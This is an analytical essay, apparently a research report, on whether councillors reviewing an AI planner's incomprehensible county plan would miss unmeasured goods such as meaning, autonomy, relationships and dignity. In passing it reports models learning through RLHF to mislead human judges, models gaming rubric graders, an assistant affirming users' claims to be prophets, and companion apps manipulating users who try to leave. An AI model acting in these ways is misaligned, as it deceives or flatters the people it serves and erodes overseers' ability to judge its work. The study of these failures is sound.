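Imagine that a county asks such a system to reorganise its buses, clinics and libraries, and the system returns thousands of linked changes. The nine councillors who must vote on the plan could read any page of it, but they couldn't tell why it cuts the 4.15 bus without understanding the other changes too. They would also receive forecasts of costs, journey times and hospital admissions, a score that combines them, and a certificate that the risk of harm is below an agreed limit. Other AI systems that had examined the plan would give their opinions.

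One of the plan's thousands of changes is to close the village library, where older residents meet. The council officer who assessed a similar closure by hand noted on page three of her memo that older residents met there. In the review of the AI's plan, that fact could be lost much earlier.

What cannot be measured may be left out when people define harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a verifier that treats harm as a yes-or-no variable, H, and checks whether an upper bound on its probability falls below an acceptable level. Somebody has to decide what counts as H. If a county counts only injuries and missed urgent treatment, a plan that leaves hundreds of people with nobody to talk to can pass, even if the proof contains no mistake.

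The definition then affects what the model includes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) explains that the model of the world need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends partly on the safety specification. This is sensible, since nobody could model everything about a county. But if neither the specification nor the objective mentions company, the modellers have no reason to include who meets whom at the library. Those meetings will then be missing from the forecasts and from the comparison with leaving things as they are. Unlike the officer, who knew that her table lacked a figure, the councillors would have no sign that anything was missing.

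In Dalrymple's draft, some of the elicitors would guard against this by searching for futures that satisfy everything people have asked for but that people would strongly disapprove of. If an elicitor described a county with short journeys, healthy residents and no lunch clubs, the councillors would see at once what they had forgotten to ask for. But the search uses the same model, so it can find a county without lunch clubs only if the model includes lunch clubs.

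Critics that don't depend on the model are more promising. A language model trained on thousands of articles about libraries would very likely mention that people meet there. The councillors would then have to weigh that remark against a column of forecasts, much like the committee that received the officer's memo.

They also shouldn't be too reassured if a dozen AI critics find nothing else missing. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers to suggest scientific hypotheses and found that the answers converged. Reviewing a county's services is a different task, but models that produce similar ideas may well miss similar things.

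Dalrymple originally wanted ARIA's programme to begin with applications in which detailed measurement was not a major difficulty, and suggested balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains. That is a reasonable way to test a new method, but ten years of success with electricity would be weak evidence that the method suits libraries. A councillor who pointed this out might seem merely afraid of computers.

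### How well people judge AI answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which AI training itself seemed to make answers harder to judge. The experiment studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Usually a second model, which imitates people's ratings, scores the answers.

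The researchers gave 35 experienced readers a long story, a question about it, two possible answers, and an AI model's choice with its argument. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a separate task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. After training, people approved of the model's work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers readers accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one version of the experiment and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent in another.

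The original result may have a more mundane explanation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the original study's code cut the stories so short that the model could not answer more than 85 per cent of the questions. The automatic scorer was not given the stories. A model trained under those conditions can learn only to sound right. When the critics reran one version with whole stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer earned higher scores while getting worse. They did not repeat the part with human readers, and they accept that training on people's approval can reward misleading them.

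So the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but better evidence of how well readers can judge answers. Even before the disputed training, the readers accepted more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers to those questions, compared with the half they would have accepted by guessing at random. They had the story in front of them and earned more for being right.

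The faulty scorer couldn't reward the right answer because it had never seen the story. Similarly, a scorer of plans that has no information about the company people find at a library couldn't reward keeping the library. When the critics reinstated the cuts but kept the newer model, the model learned little beyond guessing, and it didn't game the scorer either. Such a scorer may be more likely to produce a planner that doesn't account for company than one that deceives people about it.

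More recent studies suggest that help with checking can backfire. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI system had taken from a document. Some had only the document, some also had passages picked out by a search tool, and others had an AI-written explanation. Both kinds of help saved time, but people with the explanations relied more on the AI system's answers and were worse at spotting the wrong ones. Councillors who ask a planner to explain its plan might likewise become more confident without getting better at judging it.

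People also fall back on whatever they can see quickly. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A reader can measure length and count citations without knowing anything about the subject.

Experts also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of the assessments that a set of AI judges had made of teaching videos. Experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. They caught 51 per cent of the false positives, where an assessment reported something that wasn't in the video, and 40 per cent of the false negatives, where it missed something that was. The gap may be due to chance, but one would expect omissions to be harder to catch, because they leave no false statement on the page to notice.

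In all these studies, somebody knew the right answer. None of them tested whether people would notice that something was missing if they had never thought to look for it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that researchers know little even about why and how everyday users check AI output.

Regulators already use scores to judge AI systems whose workings they can't follow. The European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks, which are standard tests that produce a score, to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of the shortcomings of such tests and warned that people trust them disproportionately. But an official who distrusts the scores may have little else to rely on except the developer's word.

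### What training rewards

An AI planner may come to favour measured goods during training, before any reviewer sees its plans. Developers train many models on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A proof might score 1 if it passes a checker and 0 if it doesn't. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, code scored 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, although each problem had 34 tests on average.

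Many tasks have no checkable answer. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and have another model grade the answers. A rubric for medical advice might give four points for the right dose, three for listing the side effects and three for saying when to see a doctor. An answer that meets every criterion scores ten even if it would terrify the patient, and a kinder answer can't score higher. If kindness takes up space that the side effects need, training will discourage it.

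The developers could add points for kindness, but the grader would then need signs of kindness to look for, such as a sympathetic opening sentence, and the AI could learn to produce only those signs. Without those points, the AI will generally put too little effort into kindness, as in Wang and Huang's model.

Bisht and colleagues argue that the same pressure affects which problems people give to AI, and they call this the McNamara fallacy. AI methods need a numerical signal to learn from, so they draw research towards problems that have one. Their example is the search for a solid material to carry charge inside batteries. A model can generate candidates for whatever property people specify, and conductivity is an obvious choice. People may also care whether anyone can manufacture or recycle the material, but the model works only towards the target they chose.

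This argument can be overstated, because language models learn from ordinary writing, which often mentions kindness and company, before anyone scores their answers. A planner built on such a model would probably give unscored goods such as these some protection, though heavy training on scores could gradually remove it.

### Correct proofs and puzzled authors

Mathematics and theoretical computer science now have a nearly perfect measure of whether a proof is correct. Proof checkers such as Lean accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before it, so people can know that a proof is correct without following the argument. On the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a Lean-verified proof that Anthropic released in November 2026. It settled VP versus VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The same blog mentions a 17-million-line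 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wanted more than correct results, so it required every submission for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* observes that AI tools make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, or even knowing why anyone studies them. Authors who work this way probably couldn't explain their results or answer questions, which would make it harder for researchers to learn from each other, one of the purposes of the conference.

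STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video on the paper's main ideas and difficulties, with a human author visible on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The committee had advantages that other reviewers may lack. Until recently, hardly anyone could prove a hard theorem without understanding it, so a correct proof was a good proxy for understanding. Once people could use AI to prove theorems they didn't understand, the committee's own members stood to suffer, because they would have to sit through talks by people who couldn't answer basic questions. They also knew what understanding looks like. The county councillors, by contrast, may never take the 4.15 bus or meet anyone who misses the library.

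The committee was also trying to limit the number of submissions. The previous two conferences had drawn about 800 each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Even with a limit of five papers per author, STOC's public list reached 1,665. At 25 minutes each, watching every video once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. That is feasible, but busy reviewers may skip the videos, and an author could rehearse a talk that an AI system had written. Like the paper, the video is a proxy for understanding, though it is probably harder to fake. The committee calls its new policies experiments.

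Universities have the same problem when they hire. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty wants departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards. The group also wants departments to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands those works, for instance through a blackboard talk. Fortnow points out that departments counted papers long before AI, and asks why it took AI to make them put quality first.

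Some people who have noticed the loss are unsure how much it matters. In a dialogue on the same blog, Fortnow admits that he can't get excited about reading the new proofs. Most have passed Lean's checks, and he wouldn't be the person to check the rest. His co-blogger Bill says he would read them for his own enlightenment, the way he reads history. They agree that people should still know how to prove simple things, "and maybe a few tougher things as well".

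People can also come to understand an AI's proof later. Aaronson, another computer scientist, describes how Dana Moshkovitz studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with several colleagues and an AI model, then gave talks on the proof. One of the colleagues was Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. Few AI-assisted results will attract experts like these.

### Busier scientists, fewer topics

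Some losses to a group don't show up in any member's individual record. Hao and colleagues (2026), whose results Bisht and colleagues summarise, examined 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively, and a 22 per cent fall in their engagement with each other.

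AI may not account for all of the individual gains, since productive, well-funded scientists may be the first to adopt new tools. The fall in topics is also modest, and a field sometimes narrows because people have found something worth pursuing. Bisht and colleagues offer a more worrying explanation, that AI speeds up work in established fields while hard questions with little data go unstudied.

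If they are right, a scientist who checks her own publications and citations will see only improvement, and so will the committee that promotes her. Science could then come to ask fewer questions without anyone deciding that it should. Hao and colleagues showed that the range of topics can be measured, but they had to look at millions of papers to see the change, and no scientist's career depends on that range.

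### Could AI help people say what they value?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a whole society could go wrong in a similar way. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, because the easier goals give quick, measurable feedback. As AI improves, people get better at achieving what they can measure much faster than at achieving the rest. At first the results are mostly good, as they were in the hundred-unit town. Eventually, improving the measured results no longer gives people what they wanted, but by then companies and governments depend on systems that nobody really understands. This part of Christiano's argument doesn't assume that any system is hostile.

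Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do most of the work, economies and governments can keep running smoothly even when leaders disregard what people want.

Unmeasured benefits would be at particular risk, because staff often protect them without being asked. A librarian who knows that people value the library as a meeting place can complain to the council or keep the doors open for another hour. If an AI system runs the service to meet its targets, the councillors lose both her complaints and her willingness to make exceptions.

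Both arguments are forecasts and could be wrong. Christiano's depends on people being unable to change course once the proxies go wrong, but the STOC committee changed its rules quickly. Citizens who have lost their jobs to machines can still vote, and a council that keeps the legal power to reject plans still has some influence. But the STOC committee was correcting a conference, not an economy, and a legal power is of limited use to people who can't tell which plans to reject.

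AI might also help people say what they care about. Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, wants ARIA's programme to help people articulate their goals, including knowledge they find hard to put into words, and uncover hidden assumptions when they audit a specification. The county could use an AI system to interview everyone who visits the library, which it could never afford to do with human interviewers. ARIA has yet to show that the tools can achieve these aims.

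Their success depends on whether people can tell when a system has misunderstood them, which is easier than checking the plan. A woman who could never verify a whole county's timetables can read two paragraphs about why she goes to the library on Tuesdays and notice if they are wrong. But if developers reward the interviewer for how pleased people are with its summaries, it may learn to flatter them, which would be Christiano's problem again. Councillors would also still have to weigh even an accurate summary against the forecasts when they vote.

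## Would reviewers drop meaning, autonomy, relationships or dignity?

Reviewers of an AI system's plan would probably drop meaning most easily, followed by autonomy. They would be least likely to drop dignity, at least where courts enforce it. They would probably still count relationships as hours of contact, but lose some of what people value in them. No researcher seems to have tested this directly, by hiding the loss of each good in a different plan and seeing which losses reviewers miss. The ranking is therefore based on how well people can measure each good and what protects it when measurement fails.

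### Five tests

Five questions help to predict how easily reviewers would drop a good:

- Is there a measure of it that most specialists accept?
- Would that measure change within the period under review?
- Does the good lie in how an outcome comes about, rather than in the outcome itself?
- Could someone who lost it complain effectively?
- Does the law protect it?

Timing matters as much as having a measure. A council might try a plan for six months before voting to keep it, and it would learn only about effects that appeared in that time and that somebody measured.

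Planners forecast outcomes, so they can easily miss how an outcome comes about. Two villages might end up with the same bus timetable, and the same forecast journey times, even though residents debated and chose it in one village and a planner imposed it in the other.

Complaints and laws can protect a good that isn't measured. A determined family or a single judge can stop a plan whatever the surveys show. A good can do badly on most of these tests and still be fairly safe if it has one strong protection.

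Suppose the county's plan makes three smaller changes besides closing the village library. A driverless minibus replaces the retired volunteers who drive their neighbours to the clinic. A booking system assigns everyone's appointments and transport without asking them. Passengers on low incomes travel free but have to show a bright yellow card as they board. The forecasts for cost and journey time are excellent.

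### Meaning

Psychologists use accepted measures of meaning, such as the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which Michael Steger and colleagues published in 2006. People rate ten statements from 1 to 7. Five, such as "My life has a clear sense of purpose", are about whether they find their lives meaningful, and the other five are about whether they are searching for meaning. The two sets have separate scores because someone can have a purpose and still be looking for a better one.

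Much larger surveys use shorter measures. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries and plan to question them every year for five years. Their main index averages 12 answers, each from 0 to 10. Two are about meaning: how worthwhile people find what they do, and whether they understand their purpose in life. A companion paper, *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*, treats purpose as important both in itself and for its effect on health.

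The county could use these questions and still not notice what happened to its volunteer drivers. Suppose that 5 per cent of residents are volunteer drivers, a generous estimate, and that losing the work lowers their answers to both questions by 3 points. The county's average for each question would fall by 0.15, and its average on the 12-question index would fall by 0.025. That is smaller than the margin of error for the British average on the index, which was 6.79, plus or minus about 0.07, even with more than 5,000 respondents.

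The index might not fall, because two of its other questions are about money worries, and cheaper buses could raise those answers by as much as the volunteers' answers fell. VanderWeele and colleagues also analyse meaning separately. A council could do the same or simply survey the drivers, but it would first have to suspect that they had lost something because of the minibus.

The council also can't assume that people who are better off will find more meaning. In the United States and Argentina, adults who remembered financial hardship in childhood tended to report more meaning, while in Poland those who remembered living comfortably tended to report less. These correlations rely on people's memories and don't hold everywhere, but they give little reason to treat comfort as a proxy for meaning.

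All these questions measure whether life feels meaningful. The philosopher Susan Wolf argues that a meaningful life also requires engaging with something really worth doing, and a questionnaire can't check that. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude, describes a group of conversations in which the assistant kept confirming users' claims to be prophets or divine beings. Such a user might give the highest score to "I understand my purpose in life".

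A driver who misses making his Thursday trips is also in a weak position to complain. The minibus is more punctual than he was, so he would be asking the county to give his neighbours a worse service for his sake. Many people would be too embarrassed to ask. He has no legal claim either. The law protects some sources of meaning, such as religious practice, but it does not require a council to make someone's retirement worthwhile.

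### Autonomy

The law firmly protects autonomy in some large decisions. In most countries, a competent adult can refuse an operation for a bad reason or for no reason. There is no similar right to choose the time of an appointment, and a person could lose hundreds of such small choices without anyone breaking the law.

Psychologists usually measure felt autonomy, for example by asking how far people feel "a sense of choice and freedom" in what they do. This differs from actual control, which depends on which decisions people can make and whether those decisions have any effect. A resident who is happy with every appointment the system assigns her may feel free until she tries to change one and finds that she can't.

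Outsiders can assess actual control to some extent. In the Whitehall II study of British civil servants, researchers asked workers how much control they had over their work and also had personnel managers rate the jobs. A county could do something similar, but it would have to examine thousands of small decisions, most of which nobody has listed.

Much of the value of autonomy lies in how a life comes about. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. Mill's objection would apply even if the world chose a good plan, so a planner that compares only outcomes would miss it.

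People may also give high ratings to help that weakens their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for the risk that users would come to believe false things, let Claude make their moral judgements, or hand over to Claude decisions and actions that ought to express their own values. An example of the last is a user who has Claude write a whole message to a partner and sends it unchanged.

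Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

The researchers also looked at a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average where users showed signs of having already acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret.

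The ratings show that satisfaction is an unreliable sign of whether people have kept their autonomy. A council that asked residents to rate the new booking system could get excellent scores from people who had stopped making decisions they would, on reflection, have wanted to make. The ratings don't prove that people enjoy losing their autonomy, because most users never rate a conversation, those who do may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. Some may also have thought about it and preferred to delegate.

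Training may not correct this. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts how people would rate answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over someone's judgement and collected 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering answers much, so it did little to protect autonomy.

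Researchers have tried to measure support for autonomy directly. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 test messages for each of six behaviours and used an AI judge to score the replies of 25 models. The average scores were low to middling.

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Respecting a user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
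| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Helping the user learn | 33.5% |
| Declining to act as a partner, friend or adviser | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

In the tests about important decisions, a user asked the model to decide something, such as whether to quit a job, and promised to act on the answer. The model typically hesitated, then recommended a course of action. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 3.5 per cent and its o3 scored 48.8 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are a better guide to how much AI systems can vary than to how they behave today.

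An average across the six behaviours would hide differences between them. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but were the worst at respecting unusual values, such as a user's wish to put palindromes ahead of money. xAI's models did well on behaviours that only required following instructions, but badly on those that required pushing back.

People also disagree about what supports autonomy. When 468 people scored some of the same replies, each person's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The AI judge's scores agreed more closely with the human average, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as something to maximise. The benchmark also measures how an assistant replies rather than how much control a person has, so the county's booking system could always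 be polite and still leave residents with nothing to decide.

Even felt autonomy may respond too late for a short review. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, assigned at random. At the end of the two weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in felt autonomy. Two weeks later, the people who had stopped for longer reported 0.18 standard deviations more felt autonomy than the others. That result is only just significant, and about three in ten participants had dropped out by then. If the effect is real, a review that ended after the first two weeks would have missed it.

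### Relationships

Effects on relationships can be measured sooner. In the same experiment, loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more among people who gave up AI for two weeks than among those who gave it up for a day. The two-week group also met more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended.

A council that surveyed two groups once each would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. Zhao and colleagues needed fewer because they questioned the same people repeatedly. Their participants knew whether they had given up AI, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear, though the one-day group was meant to reduce that problem.

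Other trials have given different answers, partly because they compared different things. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on loneliness or on time with other people. Those who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether having one made people lonelier than having none.

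Studies of companion apps, which act as friends or partners, also have mixed results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people who talked to an AI companion every day for a week became less lonely. However, 23 per cent of the companion group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the control group. The researchers matched the remaining participants by age and similar characteristics, but this can't correct for people who left because the companion was no help. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, had no significant effect on loneliness or social health compared with playing word games.

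Researchers can measure loneliness and contact, and detect changes in them within weeks. A reviewer who insisted on seeing those figures would probably get them. But a planner could improve both figures without preserving the relationships that people had.

The county might replace the library's lunch club with a weekly call to each older resident, from a paid caller or a chatbot. Hours of contact could rise, and loneliness might fall. But at the lunch club, one woman saved a seat for a friend who couldn't hear well and repeated the jokes for her. Nobody on the weekly call would need the woman who did this for anything. The usual short loneliness scale has no question about whether anyone relies on the person answering.

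When participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment gave up AI, some of the people around them may have had more chances to be useful. Of the answers about social life, 7.7 per cent described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that the participant would otherwise have sought from an AI assistant. The researchers did not survey the people who were asked for help, so the results leave out any benefit to them.

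A survey could ask people whether they feel needed, but companion apps can produce that feeling too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that these apps appeal to users' wish to give care as well as to receive it. An audit of five major platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. One companion told the user that it existed solely for them. De Freitas predicts, but does not establish, that users may give the app some of the care they would have given to other people, and that older people who have lost relatives or pets could be especially vulnerable.

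If the prediction is right, a lonely man could report that someone needs him every evening while his brother, who does need him, hears from him less. The brother might put that down to a busy life and never think of complaining to the company or the council. The law would give him little help if he did. Many countries protect family life against interference by the state, but that protection doesn't cover a lunch club or a brother's phone call.

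### Dignity

Most measures of dignity come from medicine, and they record distress. The Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues published the Patient Dignity Inventory in 2008. Seriously ill patients use it to rate 25 possible problems, including being unable to wash or dress, feeling like a burden and not being treated with respect. A nurse can use the answers to find out what is troubling a patient.

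Equal standing, which means being treated as nobody's inferior, is harder to measure. Someone who has been treated as inferior all their life may report no distress about it, while a patient whose nurses are entirely respectful may be distressed because they can no longer walk. The passengers with yellow cards might be delighted with their free travel and rate the buses highly, even though the county has made them reveal their poverty to everyone on board.

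Another approach is to list violations of dignity. *A human right to assisted dying?* describes two such lists, by Mann and by Jacobson. Mann's includes a doctor not looking a patient in the eye, a teacher making a child stand in the corner, and rape. A reviewer could use the list to look for violations, but counting them would give a doctor's failure to make eye contact the same weight as rape.

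Some critics doubt that dignity is a separate thing to measure. The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it "a useless concept" that means "no more than respect for persons or their autonomy". Her complaint has some support from people who have to apply the idea. British nurses' professional code requires them to respect their patients' dignity, yet *Dignity in the care of older people* quotes a statement on the Department of Health's website that "there is no clarity about what dignity is".

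Defenders of dignity reply that it is not the same as autonomy. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* argues that if the two were the same, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves violate anyone's dignity, which only some libertarians would accept. The article grants that people could replace the word "dignity" with "intrinsic value", and that autonomy together with a list of basic rights would satisfy many liberals and lawyers.

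*Dignity as recognition respect* discusses Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, three gravely ill infants whose treatment led to court cases in England. The philosopher Suzy Killmister defends dignity against Macklin by defining it as the capacity to uphold one's principles. Infants don't have dignity on that definition, though they still matter morally. The article argues that dignity extends to them. If so, dignity can't be another name for autonomy, because a baby has no choices to respect. Someone who sides with Macklin could answer that the babies' interests explain everything we owe them.

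The yellow card shows why the dispute matters to reviewers. Nobody has to take a card, and those who do understand what they are agreeing to, so a reviewer checking for autonomy would probably find nothing wrong. Macklin could still object to the card, because her phrase includes "respect for persons" as well as autonomy. Her disagreement with the defenders is partly about words. But reviewers who took only autonomy from her phrase, and dropped dignity from their list as a duplicate, would miss this objection.

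Legal recognition partly makes up for dignity's lack of measures. *Is Dignity Still Necessary in Health Care?* names eight international documents that refer to dignity, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Some courts treat it as a side constraint. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects, so a larger number of people on the ground would not have changed the ruling. The court's reasoning is close to Kant's view, which *Dignity in Medicine* describes as a right never to be treated simply as a means.

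Few cases are as stark as that. *Interrogating the limits of precedent autonomy* explains that English judges speak of dignity as a universal value but accept that what it requires for a particular patient depends partly on that person's religion, culture and wishes. This flexibility is sensible when a judge can hear about one patient's life. It gives less guidance on a plan that slightly lowers the standing of several thousand people, and a court might well decide that a yellow card is tactless but does not violate anyone's dignity.

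Complaints may do more than the courts here, because a humiliated passenger can describe what happened in a sentence, and most listeners will understand at once why it was wrong. A newspaper could print a photograph of the card but would find it harder to illustrate a retired driver's loss of purpose.

### Which would go first?

The table shows how the four goods do on the five tests. The entries are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence might change several of them.

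| Test | Meaning | Autonomy | Relationships | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted measure | Yes, of felt meaning | Yes, of felt autonomy | Yes, of loneliness and contact | Mainly of patients' distress |
| Responds within months | Doubtful | Perhaps late | Yes, but effects are small | Doubtful |
| Lies in how the outcome comes about | Partly | Largely | Partly | Largely |
| Someone can complain effectively | Rarely | If they notice | If they notice | Usually |
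| Protected by law | Only some sources of it | Large choices | Family more than friends | Yes, in general terms |

It makes more sense to compare the best protection each good has than to add up the favorable entries in each column, which would treat a vague survey as equal to a court order. For dignity, the best protection is the law, backed by complaints that other people readily understand. For relationships, it is a set of measures that respond within weeks. The law protects autonomy in large decisions, but very little protects it in small ones. Meaning has only a survey, in which a serious loss to a few people would hardly show.

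Reviewers seem most likely to drop meaning, followed by autonomy, relationships and dignity, though the order of the first two is close to a guess. A council that already surveys its residents' sense of purpose every year might notice a loss of meaning sooner than a loss of control. There is also a case for putting autonomy first, since AI systems are useful largely because they decide things for people. Reviewers who forget autonomy may have a rising satisfaction score, which they could take as evidence that residents have gained, whereas those who forget meaning have no figure for it.

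Relationships rank third only if a reviewer would consider the weekly call a poor substitute for the lunch club. If being needed is what matters most in a relationship, reviewers are about as likely to drop that as they are to drop meaning, and for similar reasons.

Dignity's ranking as the least likely of the four to be dropped is the most secure, but it holds only for flagrant violations and only where people can go to court. Under a government that ignores its courts, reviewers might well drop dignity first, since it has the weakest measures of the four. People are also much less protected against small losses of equal standing than the charters' grand language suggests.

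### Understanding and the ability to change course

Reviewers might also drop understanding, which the STOC committee tried to protect with its videos. In the HumanAgencyBench tests on learning, users asked for guidance on a problem and asked the model not to give them the answer, but the typical reply explained the steps and then gave the answer.

People can lose some kinds of understanding without much harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't make a traveller with GPS less empowered. The loss is more serious when people need the understanding to check a system or take over from it. If the county's transport officers retire and nobody else learns why the old timetable had a 4.15 bus, the next council will be less able to judge the planner's next plan. Residents are unlikely to complain about that loss, and no law requires the county to keep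 the knowledge.

The ability to change course may be easier to drop than any of the four, because losing it does no harm on the day the reviewers approve the plan. A planner could price part of it fairly easily if someone asked. Suppose selling the library building is worth £5,000 a year more to the county than renting it out, or £50,000 over ten years, and a replacement would cost £500,000. Selling is then the worse choice if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the county will want the library back in that time.

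Other parts have no obvious price. The county could withdraw the yellow card within a week of the first complaint, but the volunteer drivers would be much harder to bring back. By then, some would have sold their cars and others would no longer think of Thursday as the day their neighbours needed them.

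## How can a review keep unmeasured goods in view?

Reviewers can keep unmeasured goods in view by listing them, asking how large they would have to be to change the decision, limiting how far a plan may reduce them, and listening to the people who would lose them. Developers can also build planners that are more careful with whatever their objective leaves out. Officials and researchers devised most of these remedies for plans that people could understand. When nobody can understand the plan, the remedies that still work are mostly those in which reviewers judge what it does to people rather than why it should succeed.

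### Writing down what has no number

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget reviews federal regulations for the president. Its Circular A-4 says agencies should describe each unquantified effect, say how likely it is and who would feel it, and list all such effects in a summary table with the most important ones marked. If one of them affects the choice of policy, the agency should explain why. The circular also warns that when important effects haven't been valued in dollars, the option with the largest net benefit in dollars isn't necessarily the best.

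The version in force dates from September 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but on 31 January 2025 the White House issued an executive order directing OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Cordes (2026), who had reviewed a draft of the 2023 version for OMB, writes that OMB rescinded that version the same month.

A list keeps a good on the record but doesn't give it any weight. The same order directed agencies to identify at least ten regulations to repeal for every new one, and to bring the total added cost of that year's regulations well below zero, unless the law required otherwise. That total excludes benefits, so an agency could fill a table with unquantified benefits and still have no more room under the cap.

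Readers can also miss a loss that is reported separately from the main result. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed relaxing emissions rules for some oil and gas wells. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) gives the expected economic gain in dollars in one summary table and the expected increase in emissions in another. Someone who wants a single figure will probably take it from the first table. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, complains more generally that agencies under President Trump seem blind to key benefits of the rules they are rolling back.

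If the AI planner wrote the list of unmeasured goods for the councillors reviewing the county's plan, anything missing from its model would be missing from the list too. The councillors could write their own list before they see the plan, by asking what residents would miss if it went, and then check what the plan does to each item. They could find out whether the plan closes the library, for example, without understanding why. But their list would still omit things that people hardly notice until they lose them, such as a chat with a neighbour at the bus stop.

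### How large would the loss have to be?

The circular also recommends break-even analysis, which can give a listed item some influence without an exact price. In the council officer's memo, closing the village library saves £40,000 a year, not counting the value of the company that older residents find there. If 40 of them meet twice a week for 50 weeks a year, they make 4,000 visits, so closure is worthwhile only if their company is worth less than £10 a visit. A councillor who can't put a figure on it may still feel sure it is worth more than £10, especially if the county already pays £14 for a place at a day centre. If only 15 people met once a week, the break-even figure would be about £53 a visit, and she might favour closure.

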